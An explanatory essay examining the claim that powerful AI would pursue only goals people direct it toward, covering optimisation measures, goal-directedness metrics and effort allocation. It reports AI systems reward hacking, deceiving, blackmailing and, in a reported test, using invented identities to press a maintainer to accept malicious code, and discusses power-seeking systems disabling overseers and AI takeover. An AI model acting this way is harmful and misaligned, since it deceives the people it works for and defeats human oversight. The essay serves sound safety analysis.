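# Optimisation pressure and the claim that powerful AI would only pursue goals it is directed toward

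## What optimisation pressure is, and the argument built on it

Optimisation is a search through many possibilities for one that scores well by some standard. Optimisation pressure is the amount of search and planning effort that a process aims at a given target. According to a hopeful argument built on this idea in debates about artificial intelligence, even a very capable AI would put its effort only into goals that people direct it toward, so a disaster that nobody aims at would stay unlikely.

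A traveller looking for the cheapest flight from Leeds to Lisbon in June could book the first one listed, which involves no optimisation. Comparing forty flights involves some. Trying other airports, moving the trip by a day and splitting it into two tickets involves much more, and the traveller ends up with a fare that a random pick would almost never hit. The standard that ranks the flights, here the ticket price, is the objective. It is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the traveller wants, and the cheapest flight may leave at four in the morning from an airport with no night bus. Proxies are common in machine learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train many AI systems, often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it.

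Planning is optimisation over courses of action. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes starting with a model that predicts what each action would lead to, specifying a target state, and letting an optimisation procedure find the actions that reach it. The chess computer Deep Blue did something similar when it favoured moves that fitted into a plan ending in checkmate. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses Deep Blue to define a modest sense of "aim", in which a system can aim at a state without wanting anything, as long as it selects its actions and plans in order to reach that state.

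Training is optimisation too, but it searches over a neural network's parameters, the huge number of adjustable values that determine its behaviour. A learning algorithm changes these values to improve a score. Developers of language models start by having the model imitate human text. Then, in LeCun's account, the model produces many outputs, people rate them (or a program checks them, if they are code or proofs), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the good ones more likely. The developers' algorithm does this searching, and the finished model may or may not do any searching of its own.

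### Pressure on an AI and pressure from an AI

"Optimisation pressure" can therefore mean what training applies to an AI or what an AI applies to the world, and writers easily switch between the two. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) uses the phrase both for what has shaped a powerful system from outside and for what such a system would apply to itself. It is safer to call the outside shaping "training pressure" and to keep "optimisation pressure" for effort that a system aims at a target.

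*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws the same distinction between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. A designer searches through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that keeps water in well, but the cap itself does not search. Similarly, heavy training has made most image classifiers accurate, but they do not plan. But a network might learn to run its own planning procedure, and then there would be two optimisers, the learning algorithm and the network, each with an objective.

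In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan concludes that a good definition of an optimiser should refer to the algorithm a system runs, and admits to not having one. Greatly increasing some quantity is not enough to make something an optimiser. Filan's liver enormously raises Filan's bank balance, because without a working liver Filan would be dead and earn nothing, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimising the balance. This is a reason to distinguish effort from result. Optimisation power, as distinct from pressure, measures the result by how improbable it would have been without the effort, usually in bits.

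An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how conflating the two uses can mislead. Developers train an agent to find its way through mazes, rewarding it with 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, and the agent becomes very good at reaching them. An observer correctly says that all the pressure went toward reaching doors, then infers that the agent now puts all its effort into reaching doors. But reaching something red earned the same points in every training maze, so the training record can't show which goal the agent learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may use all its skill to reach the red objects. The observer would then be wrong about the agent's aim, despite being right about the training pressure. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new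 situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The maze is a thought experiment, so it shows that the inference is invalid and leaves open how often it fails in practice.

### The direction claim

The hopeful argument can now be put in steps. The layout is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author.

1. An unlikely outcome becomes likely only if something aims effort at it.
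2. A powerful AI puts effort only into goals that people directed it toward.
3. People will not direct powerful AI toward catastrophe.

Conclusion: catastrophe stays unlikely.

The "direction claim" is the second step together with the conclusion drawn from it. "Powerful" here means well beyond a chatbot. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a system as more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies.

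Premise 1 assumes that catastrophe is improbable in the default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if the optimiser did nothing. Everyday examples support the premise. *Optimization & AI Risk* describes optimisation as squeezing the world into improbable states. For example, the writer's account is far less likely to hold a quintillion dollars than not, and getting a million takes harder optimising than getting a thousand. If improbable good outcomes need that much effort, perhaps improbable bad ones do too. The post itself, however, argues that a misaligned AI and a group using AI to stage a coup are both dangerous because they squeeze the world hard, toward states that other people would not choose.

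Premise 2 is the one specific to AI, and owning machines makes it easy to believe. Amodei describes people who think it absurd that a system trained to do what humans ask would do something dangerous unprompted. Nobody worries that a Roomba or a model aeroplane will turn murderous, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. More technical versions exist. Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that training selects for performance on tasks, not survival. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects future systems to have objectives with guardrails built in.

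The argument is also attractive because it doesn't require denying that AI will become extremely capable. On this view, capability does no harm without a bad aim. The argument keeps attention on the people who build and use the systems. It also replaces a vague fear with the potentially answerable question of who or what would be aiming at the disaster.

Premise 3 looks the safest of the three, but the argument depends on it more the more fully premise 2 holds, because a perfectly obedient system does whatever its owner asks. Amodei compares such systems to a country of mercenaries and worries that terrorists and dictators could use them.

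### Told, rewarded, aimed at

"Directed toward" in premise 2 has at least three readings. People may have *told* the system to pursue a goal. They may have *rewarded* it in training for behaviour that served the goal. Or the system's own planning may have *aimed at* the goal, in the Deep Blue sense. All three can hold at once, as when a developer rewards a chess program for winning, a user tells it to win, and it looks for winning moves, but one can also hold without the others.

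Training rewards something different from what the system was told to do whenever the person grading it makes mistakes. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes a judge who rates a system's answers and wants honest ones. An honest answer and an answer fitted to the judge's beliefs earn the same mark when those beliefs are correct, but the fitted answer earns more when they are wrong. Over the whole of training, saying what the judge will believe therefore earns higher marks than being honest, although nobody gave that instruction.

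*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates this with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent that also satisfies the faulty ones earns more reward than one that only writes correct code. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The intended motivation is then not the one that best fits the reward, but it may still survive training. The post treats fit with the reward as one influence among several, and suggests that many current models finish training without finding some of the hacks that would have increased their reward.

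The word "reward" suggests something the system is after, which obscures the difference between what training rewards and what the system aims at. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022, argues that selecting for a thing does not by itself produce a system that aims at it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the button press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. Those computations were probably about rubbish, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the robot will come to plan for button presses. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced humans who use contraception.

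Its author, who writes as TurnTrout, has partly revised this view since 2022 and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely. One of the original arguments was that a system early in training would not know about reward and so could hardly learn to seek it. TurnTrout no longer endorses that argument, because language models have already read about reward by that stage, but still holds the central claim that reward is not by definition the target. In support, TurnTrout cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model toward rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence about tampering but weaker evidence about aims in general, since, as TurnTrout also says, different motivations can produce identical behaviour.

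*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a system's motivation for scoring well in training matters a great deal once the system is in use. A system that seeks long-run power and a system with a bundle of narrow habits could behave almost identically in training, because the power-seeker scores well in order to be deployed. Given real resources, the power-seeker has reason to disable its overseers, while the system with narrow habits probably has no such plan.

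Test results disputed in the summer of 2026 seemed to show a gap between what an AI agent was told to do and what it aimed at. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer for approval, which the maintainer refused. The institute said that such risks had appeared "without specific prompting". The neuroscientist Anil Seth said Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". People had given the agent a task, but on the institute's account nobody had specifically asked for fake identities. The two statements can both be true if Seth was referring to the task and the institute to the individual steps. A defender of premise 2 can save it by counting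 every step toward an assigned task as directed by people, but must then count many actions that no one would have approved as directed too.

The argument works only if all three readings of "directed" pick out the same goals. If "directed" means *told*, premise 3 is at its most plausible, since few people would explicitly ask for a catastrophe, but premise 2 becomes a bold claim about what happens inside the machine. If it means *rewarded*, premise 3 weakens, because people can reward things without noticing, as the mistaken judge does. If it means *aimed at*, premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but people no longer do the directing, so their good intentions guarantee nothing. Both premises seem obvious when premise 2 uses the third meaning and premise 3 uses the first, but the conclusion then doesn't follow from them.

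### What a false premise would show

It is tempting to suppose that if the argument fails, catastrophe must be likely. A little probability shows why not. Let *C* be catastrophe, and let *A* be the event that some powerful AI aims serious effort at it. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Premises 2 and 3 together keep P(A) small, and premise 1 keeps P(C given not A) small. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 1%. Even if such effort always succeeded, the total would be just under 2%. Now drop premise 2 and let P(A) be 20%. If the effort always succeeds, the total is about 21%. If it succeeds one time in fifty, because the systems are clumsy or people catch them, the total is 1.2%, which is lower than the original 2%. Without premise 2, the argument no longer limits the risk to that level, but the actual risk could still be above or below it.

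A system could have goals nobody gave it without being a danger to the world. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" is a vague term. The kind of goal-directedness that training or the market favours may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything.

Amodei holds this middle position. He rejects the Roomba view because AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in ways their makers did not want. He also denies that catastrophe is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but sees a real risk that is hard to predict. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* concludes that disaster is likely by default, but it also assumes that developers train by trial and error, push their systems to be ever more ambitious and autonomous, and take no specific countermeasures.

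## How to measure how strongly a system steers toward a target

The first premise of the hopeful argument involves two quantities: how unlikely an outcome is, and how much effort something aims at it. The unlikelihood is easier to put a number on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed a way to do so in a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs a ranking of all possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences, and a default distribution. Take the outcome the optimiser reached, add up the default probabilities of every outcome ranked at least as high, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

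optimisation power = −log₂ P(doing at least this well by default)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the default probability, which is the chance of an outcome at least as good without the optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of an optimiser that reaches the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

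Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw probabilities are very small. A trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. The score also measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed no optimiser was present, so a high score suggests that there was one. But a reader of the post pointed out that if any optimiser that might be present would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

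### Picking the best of many tries

The simplest way to optimise is to draw n random samples and keep the best one. Developers do this with language models by having the model write n answers to the same question and giving the user the one that a scoring program rates highest.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far this selection moves the outcome from the default. For each outcome, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection has made it, then average over the outcomes that the selection produces. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

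For best-of-n the divergence follows from a short calculation. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the range. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. An answer of rank u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, so

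divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,024, ln n is 6.93 and the second term is just under 1, so the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives an average of 10.8 bits for the same procedure. His measure depends only on how high the winner ranks, while the divergence is reduced by the randomness that remains among possible winners. By either measure, doubling n adds about one bit, so 20 bits takes about a million draws and 30 bits about a billion.

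Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin for which heads scores higher than tails. The best of 1,024 flips is almost certain to be heads, but this only doubles the probability of heads, from a half to almost one. The divergence therefore can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats, or 1 bit), while the formula gives 5.9 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer rarely turns up twice. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest answer, so for n = 1,024 this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no single answer is likelier than about one in 21 million, a condition that long essays easily meet but yes-or-no answers do not.

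### Choosing the default and the target

Both of Yudkowsky's inputs cause problems. Suppose the traveller looking for a flight from Leeds to Lisbon finds the cheapest of forty. If the default is a flight picked at random, this scores log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. But if the default is to book the first flight the website lists, and the website sorts by price, the same booking scores zero.

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the right default "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so its default probability should be lower in the desert. But setting those probabilities requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. Another reader worried that the score depends on the observer's knowledge, since people who wrote an optimisation algorithm would not find its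 output surprising. The reply was that the default deliberately leaves out the optimiser, so knowing about it should make no difference. That seems right, but it requires imagining the world without the optimiser and with everything else in place, which is easy enough for a thermostat but much harder for an AI that half the economy relies on.

People also tend to use their own ability as the baseline. Yudkowsky notes that people may give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress, because they compare machines with what any person could do rather than with random noise.

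A different problem arises when the target is chosen after the outcome. If someone flips a coin thirty times, the exact sequence that results had about a one-in-a-billion chance, so an observer who then picks that sequence as the target can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation. Premise 1 is therefore false if taken literally, because very unlikely things happen all the time without anyone aiming at them. It has to be limited to outcomes that someone could pick out in advance. Catastrophe is such an outcome, so the narrower premise still applies to it.

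When an optimiser's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky suggests inferring them from some of the evidence and testing the inference on the rest. Attributing a goal to a system is justified only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the complexity it adds to the description. For example, there is no reason to say that a two-headed coin wants to land heads when one can just say that it always does.

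### The same result for different amounts of effort

The reader who compared tacos in Berkeley and in a desert also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best world the presser can imagine and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same small movement, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. An early reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about wealth and power, which also let people reach outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely.

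The score works as a measure of results, so this is a defect only if it is supposed to measure effort. The buttons show why results and effort need separate names. Suppose Ann knows the four-digit code to a safe and Ben doesn't. Ann opens it on the first attempt, while Ben works through the combinations and needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the default is a single random guess, both have reached a one-in-10,000 outcome, so both score 13.3 bits of optimisation power. But Ben applied thousands of times as much optimisation pressure. If the code had twenty digits, Ben could apply a lot of pressure by trying all night and would almost certainly still have no optimisation power, because the safe would stay shut.

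In a discussion under Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, a reader gives an example from computing. One program has to find the number that makes a sum come out right, which only takes subtraction. Another has to find values that make a long logical formula true, which can take enormously more work. If the problems are sized so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one, both programs score the same number of bits.

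Another reader there objected that a system that tried every possibility would get full marks. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and that a system that dies after a year of fruitless searching scores zero. This answer works, but it accounts for effort only through the deadline, so it doesn't distinguish a system that barely finished in time from one that finished in a second.

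The difference matters a lot for the direction claim because premise 2 is about where an AI puts its effort, while the harm depends on the results. If a few easy actions would have disastrous effects, a system could cause a catastrophe that measures many bits with a tiny share of its effort.

Researchers have tried to give pressure a scale of its own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat it as a dial, λ. Their system chooses its behaviour to maximise

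λ × expected proxy reward − divergence from a default policy

When λ is zero, the system does what it would do by default. As λ rises, the system gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to the default. Suppose there are two options, equally likely by default, with proxy rewards of 0 and 1. The system picks the higher-reward option 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at λ = 5. Raising λ to 50 makes almost no difference because, as with the coin, there was only one bit to gain. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so the meaning of a given λ depends on the units of reward, and λ does not measure the amount of work done.

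A more physical approach compares a system's results with the energy it uses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "empowerment", the number of bits of influence a system could have over its future surroundings. A system has zero bits if its actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if it can set the world to any of N equally likely states that it can tell apart. Dividing by the energy used gives bits per joule, a measure that *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) credits to Takahashi and Hayashi. Empowerment needs no target, which avoids one of the difficulties above, but it measures only what a system could do, not what it is steering toward. Comparisons between systems make sense only if the observer divides the world into states equally finely for each.

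### Counting how good the result is

Yudkowsky's measure in bits also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong points out that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better. A reader replied that the small gain is due to the problem itself. If half of all solutions already score 0.99 out of 1, a hundred extra bits can add almost nothing. Both points seem right, but someone assessing a danger still needs to know how much the extra bits would raise the score.

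A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent facing uncertain prospects can choose the one with the highest average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it had such a function whenever its choices meet some weak consistency conditions. But the choices don't determine the function's scale or zero point, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as utilities of 10, 40 and 50. A measure of how strongly a system steers toward a target should therefore give the same result for both sets, because they represent the same preferences.

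John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* treats optimisation as making the world easier to describe. It uses a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions, so that raising expected utility is the same as shortening the expected description. In MacDermott and Oldenziel's version, the code treats each outcome as having a probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its utility. An outcome of probability q takes −log₂ q bits to describe, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. They accept the equivalence but reject the bits as a measure of optimisation, because doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits saved.

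Their own attempt measures utility from the worst outcome upward. It takes the default expected utility above that minimum, finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and turns the share into bits. With four equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one accounts for 3 of the 6 units, so reaching it scores 1 bit. Rescaling changes nothing. But adding a fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to about 2 bits. (MacDermott and Oldenziel say that such additions push the score toward zero. On their wording it moves toward Yudkowsky's figure instead, but a score that depends on impossible outcomes is a bad score either way.)

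Later in 2023 they listed the properties they wanted in a measure. It should vary smoothly and not depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. A random mixture of two actions should score the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. They proved that any measure with all these properties is the expected value of a rescaled utility function. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. Such a measure is usable, but it adds little to the theory of optimisation. They call their result moderately strong evidence against a more interesting measure of this kind, but the theorem does not rule one out, since nobody has formally defined "interesting".

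Yudkowsky's measure fails several of the requirements. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Someone who cares about difficulty may not mind this. Robbing a stranger and getting away with it could be harder than taking a menial job that pays more, but a measure that always follows expected utility must score the job higher.

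Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the requirement about mixtures and keeps the others. When an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest divergence from the default that could have achieved at least as much expected utility. An action that changes the world without raising expected utility gets no credit.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from behaviour instead of outcomes. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour.

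The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time. The first step in calculating the mouse's MEG is to draw a causal model, in which the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The next step is to propose a goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

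The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, meaning every level of expected utility it could reach. For each level, the method takes the most random behaviour that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. In the mouse's case, the probability of a move is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the move's expected utility. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and with a very large β it always heads for the cheese. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese.

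The last step is to pick the β that best predicts the mouse's moves and compare its predictions with random guessing. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

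Fitting β solves the rescaling problem. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same. An older method uses the utilities directly, without fitting β. It predicts the actions of a mouse that always finds the cheese with an average log probability of −0.13, but this rises to −0.018 when the utilities double, even though the mouse behaves the same way.

MEG also has a built-in default, which is random choice. It can never exceed the divergence between the system's behaviour and random behaviour, and any shortfall is regularity in the behaviour that the proposed goal doesn't explain. For the mouse, MEG equals this divergence. Even a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, because MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not whether the behaviour serves the goal.

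The team tested the measure on a windy four-by-ten grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its MEG fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the official reward fell, since doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's moves, MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its route better than the official one.

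These are tiny environments, and the calculation may be intractable in large ones. The choice of what to measure also matters. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation can look perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so a language model's MEG toward the text it produces would not be very informative. A system may also pursue something the researchers never thought to include, and then its score will be misleadingly low. Low scores for every unwanted goal on a list therefore would not confirm premise 2, because the system could be pursuing a goal that isn't listed.

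### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, wandering about is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. MEG gives every behaviour there a score of zero, which is also the highest score available, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that all behaviours are equally directed toward the cheese. This objection is weak if MEG measures evidence, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a system seeks cheese.

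Their point about the grain of a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. These descriptions might fit its behaviour in the maze equally well and imply different behaviour only in other settings. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

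Inspecting a system's weights may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it, though they acknowledge that the type of classifier may partly explain the result.

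Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, reached a similar view by a different route in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as trivial, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

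Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and they look for a condition inside the system instead. A Class I system only reacts to its input. A Class II system also has a memory but handles information by fixed rules. In a Class III system, the rules change with the system's own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are. The attempt is sensible, but the classification still seems to depend on who does it. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineering term for much the same device, in Class II.

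The sceptics are right that somebody has to choose the goal, the variables and the default, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary once they have chosen. Anyone who asks how much better than chance the cheese hypothesis predicts this mouse's moves will get 0.19 nats. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

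A newer method tries to find out what information a system is acting on. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids of different sizes. Judged by behaviour alone, a model that takes a wrong turn could be either confused or not really trying. Everitt and others handle this by allowing for what a model is capable of. Arghal and colleagues instead examined how the model represented the grid, by training a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions.

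They then checked the model's mistakes against this reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were the best moves on the map, ranging from 37% to 88% depending on the type of grid. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were. The model was also drawn to keys. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went toward it.

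There is still little evidence that the model uses the map. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer in the places where the probe had read it, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

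## How one system divides its effort among several goals

The language model that went out of its way to pick up useless keys behaved as if it had two goals and one budget of moves to spend on them. Any system with several goals has to divide its effort somehow, and the share of effort a goal gets can decide whether the system reaches it. Suppose that each try at some target succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

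1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% in 1,000 tries, about 63% in a million, and almost 100% in ten million. A system that can make 20 million tries will therefore probably hit the target if it spends 5% of its effort there (a million tries), and almost certainly miss if it spends 0.005% (1,000 tries).

So far this favours premise 1 of the hopeful argument, that an unlikely outcome becomes likely only if something aims effort at it. But a small share of the system's effort can still be a large amount. If the system becomes a thousand times faster, 0.005% of its effort is a million tries, and it now has a 63% chance of hitting a target it used to miss almost every time. The formula also assumes blind guessing, whereas Ann needed only one try because she knew the code to the safe.

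Other outcomes happen unless someone prevents them, so it is dangerous for a system to spend none of its effort on preventing them. A garden fills with weeds if the gardener spends no time weeding, even though nobody aims for that result.

Human extinction could be an outcome that takes effort to cause or one that takes effort to prevent, depending on the circumstances. In a world much like today's, killing everyone would probably take a lot of deliberate work. If machines were covering the Earth with factories and surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, it might instead take work to keep people alive. Premise 1 relies on the default distribution, but an AI pursuing some other goal is still acting on the world. If human survival takes effort, it is not reassuring that the AI puts effort only into other goals, and it matters how much of its effort would go towards keeping people alive.

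### A goal's weight and its share of effort

A goal with 5% of the weight in a system's preferences gets 5% of its effort only in a special case. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort and spends x units on a major goal with a weight of 95% and y units on a minor goal with a weight of 5%.

Suppose first that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort on a goal adds the same amount of value. The system then maximises

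0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln y

At the best split, moving a little effort from one goal to the other gains nothing, so 0.95/x = 0.05/y. Since x and y add up to 100, the major goal gets 95 units and the minor goal gets 5.

With linear returns, each unit of effort adds as much as the one before. If effort is equally productive on both goals, a unit adds 0.95 when spent on the major goal and 0.05 when spent on the minor one. The major goal therefore gets all 100 units and the minor goal gets none, even though the system gives it some weight. The minor goal would get effort only if each unit achieved at least 19 times as much there as on the major goal. Square-root returns fall between these cases, and give the minor goal about 0.28 units.

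Some goals can be finished. Suppose that meeting the minor goal in full costs c units, that meeting it in part is worth nothing, and that the major goal is linear and would reach a score of 1 if it got the whole budget. Meeting the minor goal then gains 0.05 and loses 0.95 × c/100. This is worthwhile only if

c < 100 × 0.05/0.95

or about 5.3 units. The system meets the goal in full if it costs 5 units and ignores it if it costs 6. If the major goal had square-root returns, its last few units would be worth less, and the system would pay up to 10.2.

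The same rule holds for much smaller numbers. When the major goal is linear, a system will also meet a minor goal that can be completed, provided the share of resources it needs is smaller than the minor goal's weight divided by the major goal's. A goal with a billionth of the major goal's weight will therefore be met if it needs only a trillionth of the resources. Developers can reason the same way about their AI systems. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take so little to satisfy that refusing makes a cooperative situation adversarial for no good reason.

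Developers might also be able to influence the shape of the returns. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system with linear returns would value the gamble at 50 and the certain $40 at 40, while one with square-root returns would value them at 5 and about 6.3. The aim is to make a misaligned AI prefer a modest, safe payment to a risky rebellion. This would not by itself give a minor goal a larger share, because each goal would need its own diminishing returns. If they apply only to the weighted total, the system still maximises that total by giving everything to the major goal.

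### An AI that cares slightly

These results bear on a long dispute about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would spare people if it cared about them slightly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued one side in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post mainly about an AI with no concern for people. Soares argues that such an AI need not choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things, because it can take both. Even if it never touched the biosphere, everything would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun. He agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would keep them, just as some horses survived the arrival of cars because some people like horses. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is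 almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied under the post that it had skipped the important question, which was whether an AI is likely to have even a very weak preference about people, for or against. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a preference that weak would outweigh the gain. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%. Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people, since many were stuck on that point. He found the reasons for expecting slight kindness implausible but did not claim high confidence that they were wrong.

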